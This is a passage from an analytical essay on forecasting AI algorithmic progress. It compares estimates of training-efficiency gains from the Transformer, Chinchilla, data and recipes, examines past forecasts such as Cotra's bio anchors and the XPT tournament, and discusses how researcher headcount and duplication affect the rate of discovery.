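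*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to compare efficiency gains with and without growth in compute. On those figures, efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 as compute actually grew. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155×, and nearly all of that gain would still have come from the Transformer.

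The choice of reference algorithm can make the trend disappear. The efficiency gain of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models over LSTMs grows 63% a year. The same models' gain over ordinary Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, is 2× in every year, so its growth rate is zero. Both measurements are correct, but the first measures how far LSTMs have fallen behind, while the second measures whether developers have better methods than they used to.

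If a forecasting question defined "a tenfold rise in training efficiency" relative to the LSTM, larger training runs alone would produce that rise in under five years. A question about new discoveries has to use the best method available on the day of the forecast as the reference.

The size of the gain from a discovery also depends on how much compute is in use when it arrives. Forethought reports that the earlier version of the paper put the Transformer's advantage at about 91× at the compute used to introduce it in 2017, with the rest coming as training runs grew. The same idea would have brought a smaller jump in 2012 and a larger one in 2023. Forethought also points out that a method worth 3× today might be worth 100× if researchers found it only after compute had grown further. The record of past gains therefore depends partly on when each method was found, and a forecaster shouldn't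 assume that another discovery as important as the Transformer would bring an equally large jump.

### Weak points in the reconstruction

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Extending the LSTM's line to 10²² FLOP assumes that it stays straight up to more than a hundred thousand times the compute of the largest run. Ho, who broadly accepts the argument, calls the extrapolation heroic in his Epoch AI review and warns that scale dependence might change with scale.

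A small error in the LSTM's slope changes the total greatly when extrapolated that far. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the exponent without holding the measured loss fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two large changes still supplied most of the gain in every case. If the scale-invariant part stays at 2.6×, their share is 85% at a total of 485× and 91% at 35,860×. A forecaster can therefore rely much more on the finding that these two changes supplied most of the gain than on the estimated total.

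The slope also depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs. They searched for the best learning rate at several sizes and checked that a second layer did not help. They left out dropout because it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5 in a test. But very few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, while the whole field has worked on Transformers for years. Researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until one group found settings that made it perform nearly as well. Similar settings may exist for large LSTMs, and if they do, the 352× is too high. The 352× could also be too low, because the models saw only 128 tokens at a time and the experiments could not measure any advantage the Transformer has on longer passages.

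Mixture of experts may not be scale-invariant. Forethought cites two later studies in which its advantage keeps growing with compute. One estimates the advantage at 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, both well above the 2× in the reconstruction. If 7× were right for 2023, the Transformer's share of the total gain would fall to about 63% and mixture of experts would account for 21%. There would then be three large changes rather than two, together making up 97% of the gain.

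Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago team that independently supports scale dependence. The team reviewed the literature, ran some small tests, and found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

The study ends in 2023 and covers only the first stage of training, so it leaves out reasoning models, which may be another large change. It also includes no experiments on data. Fogelson, one of its authors, stressed in an online discussion that the team doesn't claim better data must account for the remaining gap. Their method would have trouble detecting a gain from better data, because they measured loss on text from the same collection the models had trained on. A dataset full of textbook explanations could make a model much better at answering questions without making it better at predicting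 ordinary web pages.

### Better data or better models

Before any such experiment had been run, Millidge argued that data accounted for the larger part of the gain. His evidence was that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 with almost the same architecture. He attributed nearly all of the difference to training data. Developers now collect or generate data to match the tasks they want a model to do, including benchmark tasks, whereas the older models learned from mostly unselected web pages. Spending is consistent with his view, since the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around a billion dollars. But Millidge was writing from experience and offered no measurements. He suggested training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute, and expected the data to make the larger difference.

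Patel and Han's experiment is close to the one he proposed. Their model recipes run from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025. Their datasets range from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to select text that improves models. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gains were 12.0× from data and 3.7× from recipes, so data accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

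That split depends on the order of the upgrades, because the joint gain was only about 15×. Changing the data first gives 12× from the data and a further 1.25× from the recipe, so the recipe's share is 8%. Changing the recipe first gives 3.7× from the recipe and 4× from the data, which raises the recipe's share to 48%. Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but additive effects on scores don't guarantee that the savings in compute will multiply.

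The experiment also leaves out both of the large changes in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Every recipe is a Transformer, and Patel and Han chose the best balance of size and data for each combination, which removes the Chinchilla correction. Their 3.7× therefore measures what six years of further work on architecture and training added. It is higher than the 1.33× between the Retro and modern Transformers but still modest, so the two experiments are compatible. Most of the architectural gain came early and from very few changes, and data made the larger difference after that.

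Patel and Han list several reasons for caution. Scores on their benchmarks were noisy, and the full grid of 49 combinations used only one run each. They tuned the learning rate but few other settings. Models trained on the Pile, a newer and more varied dataset than OpenWebText, scored much worse than those trained on OpenWebText. This is probably because the Pile contains patents, legal opinions and computer code, while the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in plain English. In this experiment, "better data" therefore means data that improves scores on those questions.

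They also think that efficiency is the wrong measure for much of the work on models, because the main benefit of that work was to make very large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such an improvement may show no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP and still be essential at 10²⁵. Data filtering may show the opposite pattern. Forethought cites a paper which finds that filtering helps at small amounts of compute but does harm at large enough ones. If both effects are real, small experiments overstate the importance of data and understate that of models.

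Ho's Epoch AI review gives a reason to think data still matters at the frontier. Capabilities improved in the year before the review appeared, although training compute had not grown much. Scale-dependent improvements can't explain this because they need growing compute to produce a trend, but better data or better post-training can. But Ho also notes that some studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude synthetic data and distilled models.

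### Many small multipliers or very few

Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models and says so, sorts progress since 2018 into five categories in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

1. Changes to the core learning method. Apart from the Transformer itself, he guesses that these came to less than 10×, or about 30% a year.
2. Methods that let models handle much longer passages. He thinks these were important but can't put a number on them.
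3. Engineering for particular chips and training set-ups. This might bring 20× over a careless first version, but it has a ceiling, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.
4. Better data, including text written by paid experts and text generated by stronger models.
5. Changes that are hard to express as efficiency, such as training with human feedback or training models to reason at length.

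Byrnes tested this on nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy put its training cost at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests this could be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from core methods, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data. Since he picked the last three factors himself, this shows only that his account is possible. Still, core methods and data together come to 40×, or about 1.7× a year, close to the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured.

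In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that every frontier company finds gains of around 1.2×, 2× and occasionally 10×, which would amount to a much larger stream of discoveries. He doesn't say how often the 10× gains come, which determines how much of the progress came from a few large changes. If efficiency improves 4× a year, as he guessed, one 10× gain every two years would supply 83% of the total on a log scale, one every four years 42%, and one every ten years 17%. Several companies may also find the same improvement independently, in which case it should count only once for the field.

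Byrnes reads Amodei as claiming a gain of at least 3,000× over seven years, which he considers incompatible with his own estimate of under 10×. Some of his commenters replied that Amodei's figure of 4× a year was a guess about the present rate, not the whole period. Amodei also cites an estimate of 1.68× a year from 2020. If progress ran at 1.68× a year for half of the seven years and 4× a year for the other half, the total would be about 790×, which is much lower than 3,000× but still far above 10×.

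Most of the remaining disagreement may be about what to count. Amodei measures savings in dollars and includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. Byrnes suspects that some of these get counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, falls to 40% because they are harder to coordinate, and then gets back to 60%. Its engineers have achieved a 1.5× improvement, but the company uses its chips no more efficiently than it did at the start. Byrnes's 10× for core methods, Patel and Han's 12× for data and 3–20× for engineering multiply to between 360× and 2,400×, a range that includes 790×. Separate gains rarely multiply in full, so this range is probably too high.

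Alternatively, companies may have large discoveries they haven't published. One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed to Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 language model. On a test of common sense, it did as well as two open models from 2023 that had used about ten times as much compute, and nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explained the difference. The commenter took this as a sign of unpublished methods. Byrnes answered that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about twenty times as much text from books. Forecasters would want to classify a tenfold gain like this one, but outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart.

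### Experiments that would settle the disagreement

Training a larger LSTM would be the cheapest useful experiment. If Gundlach and colleagues' fitted line holds, an LSTM trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP should reach a loss of about 4.02 on their text. In their sensitivity test, the steeper line, which reduces the total gain to 485×, predicts 3.92, and the shallower line, which raises it to 35,860×, predicts 4.11. These predictions follow from their published exponents, and differences of that size should be measurable with careful tuning. Patel and Han trained many models with 10¹⁹ FLOP, so this amount of compute is practical, although LSTMs make poor use of modern chips.

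To settle how much of the gain came from data, someone would need to rerun Patel and Han's grid at 10²¹ or 10²² FLOP and measure loss on a fixed text alongside the benchmarks. If data matters less for large models, the gain from newer datasets should shrink as compute grows, and if the newer recipes are scale-dependent, the 3.7× gain from them should increase.

Only a frontier company could test Amodei's size classes directly. It would train models with its current recipe and plain 2020 Transformers on the same data and chips, at several amounts of compute, and then add the newer methods to the Transformers one at a time, in more than one order. If Byrnes is right, the total efficiency gain would be at most about 10×. If the gains Amodei describes come mainly from better methods, the total would be in the hundreds, and one or two of the added methods would each contribute around 10×.

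## Checking what past forecasters foresaw and missed

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction supplied most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. If nobody foresaw them, people may not foresee the next such change either. How well people have predicted the ordinary yearly rate of improvement also matters, because an error in that rate, compounded over a decade, can make a forecast as wrong as a missed discovery would.

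### When the large changes became public

Researchers publish an idea, somebody shows it works well at a useful scale, and other developers adopt it. Months or decades can separate these steps. The table gives approximate dates for four large changes. The last is reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model works through problems at length and its developers reward the attempts that succeed.

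| Change | Idea published | Value shown | Widely adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017, in translation | 2018–2019 |
| Chinchilla correction | 2022 | 2022 | 2022–2023 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017–2021, in large language models | 2023–2024 |
| Reasoning models | 2022 or earlier, for step-by-step reasoning | September 2024 | 2025 |

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of any of these breakthroughs that gave both a date and a size. Still, an attentive outsider could have known more about some than about others.

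The Transformer is the best candidate for a surprising idea. Some translation systems had used attention since 2014, but only as an addition to a network that read one word at a time. The 2017 design dropped that network, and developers switched to it quickly. But because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, even someone who fully understood the paper in 2017 couldn't have predicted from it how large the gain would be in 2023.

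Mixture of experts was 26 years old when Google researchers used it to build a very large language model in 2017, so the idea could hardly have surprised anyone who knew the literature. People still disagree about how much it improves efficiency. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes starts from a gain of 2× and raises it to perhaps 3× after a commenter pointed to refinements in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The studies that Forethought cites give much higher figures. A forecaster in 2017 could have listed the method as a candidate but would have needed a very wide range for both the adoption date and the gain.

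Reasoning models spread fastest. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek had essentially replicated the approach by January 2025. Amodei explained at the time that several companies could do this at once because they were all spending so little on the new stage of training that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected companies to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. A forecaster who fitted a trend to those first few months would have been extrapolating from the period when gains cost the least.

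### Why the Chinchilla error lasted two years

Kaplan and colleagues published advice on how to balance model size and data in January 2020, and DeepMind corrected it in March 2022. Every developer already had to choose this balance, so the correction didn't require a new kind of method. According to Byrnes, developers kept other such settings close to their best values, but this error lasted because it did little harm in small runs and was expensive to find.

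DeepMind's formula for the loss gives a rough check on the first reason. By the formula, a developer who followed the old advice used 1.2 times as much compute as necessary with 10²⁰ FLOP, 1.9 times with 10²¹ FLOP, and 7 times with 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer following the advice at that scale would have used roughly 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the formula, OpenAI used about 3 times as much compute as necessary, and would have used 11 times as much if it had followed the advice exactly.

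The waste therefore became serious only in 2020, and OpenAI avoided part of it by departing from the advice. The expense of the experiments seems the better explanation for why it then took almost two years to find the error. Somebody had to train many models with different balances of size and data, and some had to be large because small models show almost no difference.

A forecaster listing possible breakthroughs in 2021 would probably have left this one out because the question looked settled. A forecaster today could look for similar errors by checking which standard settings are based on experiments far smaller than the runs that use them. This would help her guess where a correction might come from, but not when.

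### DeepSeek and the trend

DeepSeek released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.58 million. Many people compared this with the billions that American companies were spending on AI, and the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for training, fell about 17%. Amodei argued that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

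The two readings compare different costs. If the alternative cost $1 billion, DeepSeek's $5.58 million was lower by a factor of about 180, equal to 3.7 years of progress at Amodei's rate of 4× a year. But the $5.58 million covers one training run. Bank of America called the figure misleading because it leaves out research, experiments and data, as the news site PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025). Amodei estimated that the 50,000 advanced chips DeepSeek reportedly had would cost around $1 billion, so its total spending was not vastly different from that of the American companies.

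For a comparison of single runs, he disclosed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". At $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, and at anything from $20 million to $50 million it was 3.6 to 9 times cheaper. Amodei thought V3 matched American models 7 to 10 months older, and that it was still about 2× behind the leading ones on the scaling curve. He allowed 4× for roughly a year of progress and 2× for the weaker performance, and concluded that an 8× saving would be normal. Using his 7 to 10 months in place of a full year gives a slightly stricter test:

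| Yearly gain assumed | Saving expected of V3 |
|---|---|
| 1.7× (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) | 2.7–3.1× |
| 2.7× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 3.6–4.6× |
| 4× (Amodei, 2025) | 4.5–6.3× |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess, 2026) | 7.7–13.6× |

A saving of 5.4× fits Amodei's own rate well, but he published that rate after V3 came out. He also runs a competing company and was arguing for export controls on chips, an argument that a real Chinese breakthrough might have undermined. The 2.7× rate is a fairer test because Ho and colleagues published it months before V3 came out. It predicts a saving slightly smaller than 5.4×, but the difference is well within the uncertainty about what Sonnet cost. A forecast based on the 2020 rate would have been off by a factor of about two. The result also depends on Amodei's judgement that V3 was 2× behind. Without that allowance, every figure in the right-hand column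 halves, and V3 looks somewhat ahead of the 4× trend.

The timing of the market reaction also suggests that efficiency was only part of the surprise. V3, with its low training cost, had been out for about a month when R1 set off the fall in Nvidia's shares. Amodei considered R1 the less innovative of the two, and suspected that it drew attention partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning. He thought the real novelty was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected savings. But a model can contain a new method even when its cost follows the trend. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, an experimental version that the ARC Prize team considered more important than R1.

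### The biological anchors forecast

The best-known forecast to depend on an efficiency trend is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform the economy. She first estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. She then forecast hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to find when developers could buy enough compute, given that better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Her median date was 2050.

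Ajeya Cotra assumed in her Bio Anchors report that better algorithms would halve the compute needed to train transformative AI every 2 to 3.5 years, a gain of 1.2–1.4× a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's review from February 2026, quotes her reasoning at length. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found a halving time of 16 months. The same study cited a solver benchmark with a halving time of 13 months, and the researcher Paul Christiano told her that Grace's survey was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

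Cotra then lengthened the halving time, because both sources dealt with narrow tasks that had clear benchmarks, and large groups of researchers could work directly on improving the scores. Nobody could do that for transformative AI, because nobody had trained a transformative model yet. Building one might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She warned that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model and had spent less time on it than on any other main component.

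According to Alexander, Cotra assumed a gain of about 30% a year, when the true figure was 200%, or 3×. He blames the choice of benchmark, which was matching AlexNet's performance. By 2019 this was an easy task for which the most accessible improvements had already been made, and measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra also lowered Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 1.7× a year to 1.3×, which accounts for about 30% of the gap between her figure and 3× on a log scale. The other 70% was already present in the estimate she started from.

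Alexander finds that Cotra forecast effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, while it actually grew 10.7×. On a log scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap. The rest comes from physical compute, partly because companies lengthened their training runs, which Cotra had left out. Alexander concludes that one badly estimated number can ruin a whole forecast, and that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to being right.

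That conclusion is probably too strong. Alexander relies on a 2025 recalculation of Tom Davidson's later model, which built on Cotra's and had the same problem. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, apparently the recalculation he means, new growth rates for compute and algorithms moved the date of full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. A new estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate, applied alone, moved it from 2040 to 2032. Together, the two changes moved it to late 2028. In that model, the estimate of how far AI still had to go mattered at least as much as the growth rates.

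The 3× figure may also not be the right one to compare with Cotra's assumption. Her model started from the methods of 2020, which already included the Transformer. The 3× comes from data that begin in 2012, so part of it probably reflects the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, a gain that didn't help developers who already used Transformers. Byrnes estimates that core learning methods, apart from the Transformer, have improved by about 30% a year since 2018, which is almost exactly what Cotra assumed. But her model needed an estimate of all software progress, including better data. Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57× a year is closer to hers in what it measures and the years it covers, although it comes from small models.

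| If the true yearly gain was | Cotra's error after five years |
|---|---|
| 1.57× (Patel and Han) | 2.6× |
| 3× (Alexander's review) | 65× |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 27,000× |

Her figure was too low on all three, but they disagree enormously about how much it mattered.

Some readers criticised Cotra's algorithmic forecast early. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that it rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and predicted faster algorithmic progress. He also argued that the model should have used distributions that change over time, rather than single values, for quantities such as the halving time. Alexander writes that, as a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as the current median forecast. With a wide distribution for the efficiency trend, Cotra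 could at least have seen how much her answer depended on it.

### Tournament forecasts of efficiency

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and the rest were experts on various large-scale risks. One question was how much training efficiency on image classification would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030.

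In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar compared the superforecasters' answers with Cotra's. The superforecasters' medians imply that the compute required would halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030, a gain of about 1.5× a year. This is faster than Cotra's assumption but slower than Hernandez and Brown's trend on the same measure. The median forecasters expected progress to slow, and only those above the median extended the trend. Participants gave sensible reasons for a slowdown: researchers had turned to building larger models, high growth rates are hard to sustain, and past gains had been lumpy.

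By December 2022, two months after the tournament closed, Epoch AI had published its nine-month halving time for image models. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the ranges, given here as yearly gains:

| | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.2–1.6× | 90% |
| Experts | 1.4–1.7× | 90% |
| Epoch AI | 2.2–5.6× | 80% |

Neither group's range overlaps with Epoch AI's. That doesn't prove the forecasters wrong, because Epoch AI's estimate covered vision and language over an earlier period and used a different method. Settling the question for 2024 would require knowing the least compute that can now match AlexNet. One team had noticed models that seemed to need much less compute than the official record holder, and suspected that large gains had already happened but gone unrecorded. A forecaster on such a question is partly predicting whether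 researchers will measure the gain.

The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews 38 resolved questions but gives no result for training efficiency. On four tests of AI capability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcome that occurred, and experts in the field 24.6%. The biggest miss was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025 and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. But capability grows with spending as well as efficiency, and they also underestimated spending. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and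 Hadshar reports that Epoch AI's estimates had already passed it in 2023.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no good evidence that it beat the trend either. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Even so, someone who expects efficiency gains to slow down should have a more specific reason than a general feeling that fast growth cannot last.

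In a more recent test, Scher predicted catch-up of 20× and the critic, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, predicted about 13×. Both thought 3× a year was too low, so the result will be better evidence of how fast the trend is than of whether a fast trend exists. The year they chose has only just ended, and settling the question depends on outside estimates of compute.

### Wrong slopes and missed jumps

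On this record, forecasters erred more by misjudging the rate of steady progress than by missing a jump. Cotra allowed for jumps by treating steady progress separately from the chance of a breakthrough that would make an impossibly expensive model affordable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, criticised her approach because he expected a change of paradigm that no efficiency trend could capture. As of February 2026, Alexander had seen no such change. He counts only two sudden changes in trend in the history of AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in METR's time horizons around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The first was already in Cotra's data, and she wasn't forecasting time horizons.

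The evidence consists of three forecasts of the efficiency trend, from Cotra, Davidson and the tournament. They are not independent, because Davidson's model built on Cotra's, and both Cotra's estimate and the tournament question relied on the same series of image classifiers. DeepSeek adds one case in which a saving surprised people even though a published trend had roughly predicted it. All three forecasts date from 2020 or later, so none of them tested whether anyone could foresee the Transformer.

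Slope errors and missed jumps are also hard to tell apart afterwards. If a discovery helps more as training runs grow, a forecaster who underestimates it will seem to have chosen too low a slope. If the true rate is 3× a year, Cotra's forecast was off by 65× over five years, which is nearly as much as missing two tenfold jumps. At 1.57× a year, the error is smaller than one such jump. Uncertainty about the slope alone can therefore change a forecast by more than a tenfold discovery would. Until researchers measure the rate better, a forecaster should give several slopes serious weight before deciding how much to add for a jump.

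## Adjusting for the number of researchers

Most of the data behind any base rate comes from years when far fewer people worked on machine learning than now. A larger field should find improvements sooner. How much sooner depends on how often researchers repeat one another's work and how much harder each discovery is than the last.

### From headcount to a hazard rate

Suppose n researchers are looking for an improvement, and each has an independent chance p of finding it in any year. If p is small, the group's hazard rate is np and its expected wait is 1/(np). With 100 researchers and p = 0.1%, the rate is 0.1 a year and the expected wait is ten years. With 1,000 researchers, the expected wait is one year, and the chance of a discovery within a year rises from about 10% to 63%.

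In practice the chances aren't independent. Researchers read the same papers and try many of the same approaches, and an approach that fails for one of them will usually fail for the rest. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power λ, usually between 0 and 1:

new rate = old rate × (new n / old n)^λ

At λ = 1, duplication causes no loss. At λ = 0.5, the rate grows with the square root of effort, so ten times as many researchers raise it 3.2 times and cut the ten-year wait to 3.2 years.

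Researchers also differ in ability. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that one scientist of genius does the work of a considerable number of others. Suppose ten of the 100 researchers account for 90% of the group's chance of success. Adding 900 people like the other ninety would then only double the rate, cutting the wait to five years. Merton also pointed out that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many people tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. The same missing data makes p very hard to estimate.

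### How often people make the same discovery

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such independent discoveries, which Merton called "multiples". Merton's own collection had 264, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton assembled 1,434 over a decade. Merton took multiples as a sign that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people turn to the problem.

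The usual model of multiples is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number of people who make a given discovery is μ, the chance that exactly k people make it is e^(−μ)·μ^k/k!. With μ = 1, nobody makes 37% of the possible discoveries, one person makes another 37%, and two or more people make the remaining 26%. So about 42% of the discoveries that somebody makes have more than one discoverer.

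In *Abstracts 1-199*, which summarizes his papers, Simonton reports that this distribution predicts almost all the variation in Merton's counts and in Ogburn and Thomas's. Unlike Merton, he concluded that if the model is right, many possible discoveries never happen and luck matters a great deal. In a later study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance explained the pattern better than either the state of knowledge or individual genius.

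Lists of multiples leave out discoveries that only one person made, so the model estimates their number from the ratio of triples to doubles. With μ = 1, there should be one triple for every three doubles. Simonton suspected that the lists miss many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If so, the ratio is too high, and so is any estimate of μ based on it.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, dispute the Poisson fit itself. They examined Merton's list, Simonton's list, 880 cases from a database of protein structures, and 624 cases from a search of citation records. In all four sets, discoveries with many discoverers were more common than a Poisson distribution allows. With μ = 1, only about one multiple in seventy should have five or more discoverers. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports two problems with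 the index used in the citation search. One missing citation can move the index from its lowest value to its highest, and the index can miss a simultaneous discovery when one of the papers cites the other. But the other three sets show the same long tail, as we would expect if some ideas attract far more people than others.

A more basic objection is that a list of examples can't show how common multiples are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count duplicates among all discoveries of some kind. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, about 2.5% of projects would be beaten to a result by the time they were done. Among protein structures from 1999 to 2017, 2.9% had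 more than one independent discoverer. The figure for American patents was about 0.02%. These rates are far below 42%, though they cover mostly routine work.

### What duplication implies about extra researchers

The share of duplicates gives an estimate of λ. Suppose there is a fixed list of discoveries that a field could make in some period. The number it makes is proportional to 1 − e^(−μ), and μ rises in proportion to effort. The percentage increase in discoveries from 1% more effort is then

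λ = μe^(−μ) / (1 − e^(−μ))

λ is exactly the share of discoveries that have only one discoverer. At μ = 1 it is 0.58, not far from the square-root rule's 0.5. If only 2–3% of discoveries are duplicates, λ is about 0.97 and duplication hardly matters. The result still holds when some ideas attract many more people than others.

A direct estimate is much lower. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program with a detailed public record, and found a λ of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. They measured effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's shared testing platform, so their λ doesn't reflect only the number of researchers. Part of the difference is probably because a count of multiples leaves out duplicated failures, such as two teams wasting a year on the same bad idea. Erdil and colleagues also cite a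 meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, which economists call "stepping on toes".

Duplication is also much more common for ideas that look important beforehand. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. He estimates that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will publish it in the twenty years after the original researcher gives up. At 10% a year, which he thinks plausible for important ideas, that chance is only 12%. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect are the most at risk of going undiscovered.

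Unexpected breakthroughs often come from neglected ideas or questions, as the Chinchilla correction did. Extra researchers on a neglected idea would seldom duplicate one another's work, so each would count almost in full. But newcomers tend to join topics that already look promising. If a field grows tenfold and nearly all the new people work on popular methods, the number working on neglected ideas may barely change.

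Research communities that lose contact also indicate how much discoveries depend on who is looking. The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less similar each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities during the Cold War. The mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, then learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. Many capable people in America had therefore not pursued a subject that was flourishing in the Soviet Union.

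Merton notes that scientists often overlook a published discovery until somebody makes it again, and that others are more likely to notice a discovery when several people make it independently. Extra researchers may therefore lead developers to adopt a method sooner, even if they don't speed up its discovery.

### Rising difficulty

If the easiest discoveries come first, each later one takes more effort. Economists combine this effect with duplication in a research production function:

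growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. A positive β means progress gets harder as efficiency rises. In a field that advances only by tenfold jumps, the growth rate is proportional to the hazard rate, so after each jump the same effort takes 10^β times as long, on average, to produce the next one. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues put β at 0.48, which makes each tenfold gain three times as hard as the one before.

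When efficiency and effort both grow exponentially, the left-hand side is constant, so βg_A must equal λg_I, where g_A and g_I are the two growth rates. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

This r is the returns to research, so at r = 2 a doubling of cumulative effort quadruples efficiency.

The best-known evidence on difficulty comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who argued in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year, while research effort grew by 5.15%. Over the whole period, research effort rose nearly thirtyfold and productivity about 2.5-fold. Assuming λ is 1, they estimated β at about 3.1 and r at about 0.32, so doubling research effort raises productivity by only a quarter.

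Erdil and colleagues reanalysed these data and found only weak evidence that research effort affected productivity at all. The two series rose together so steadily that 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra research made no difference. Few people would believe that, but their reasons for doubting it have to come from outside these data. Critics had already objected that the result depends on how one measures research effort.

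Erdil and colleagues estimated the following returns for software. The interval for chess is calculated from its standard error, and the last column from the central estimate.

| Field | Period | Returns to research | 90% interval | Efficiency gain when effort doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 1.8× |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 2.7× |
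| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 3.0× |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 12× |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 2.1× |

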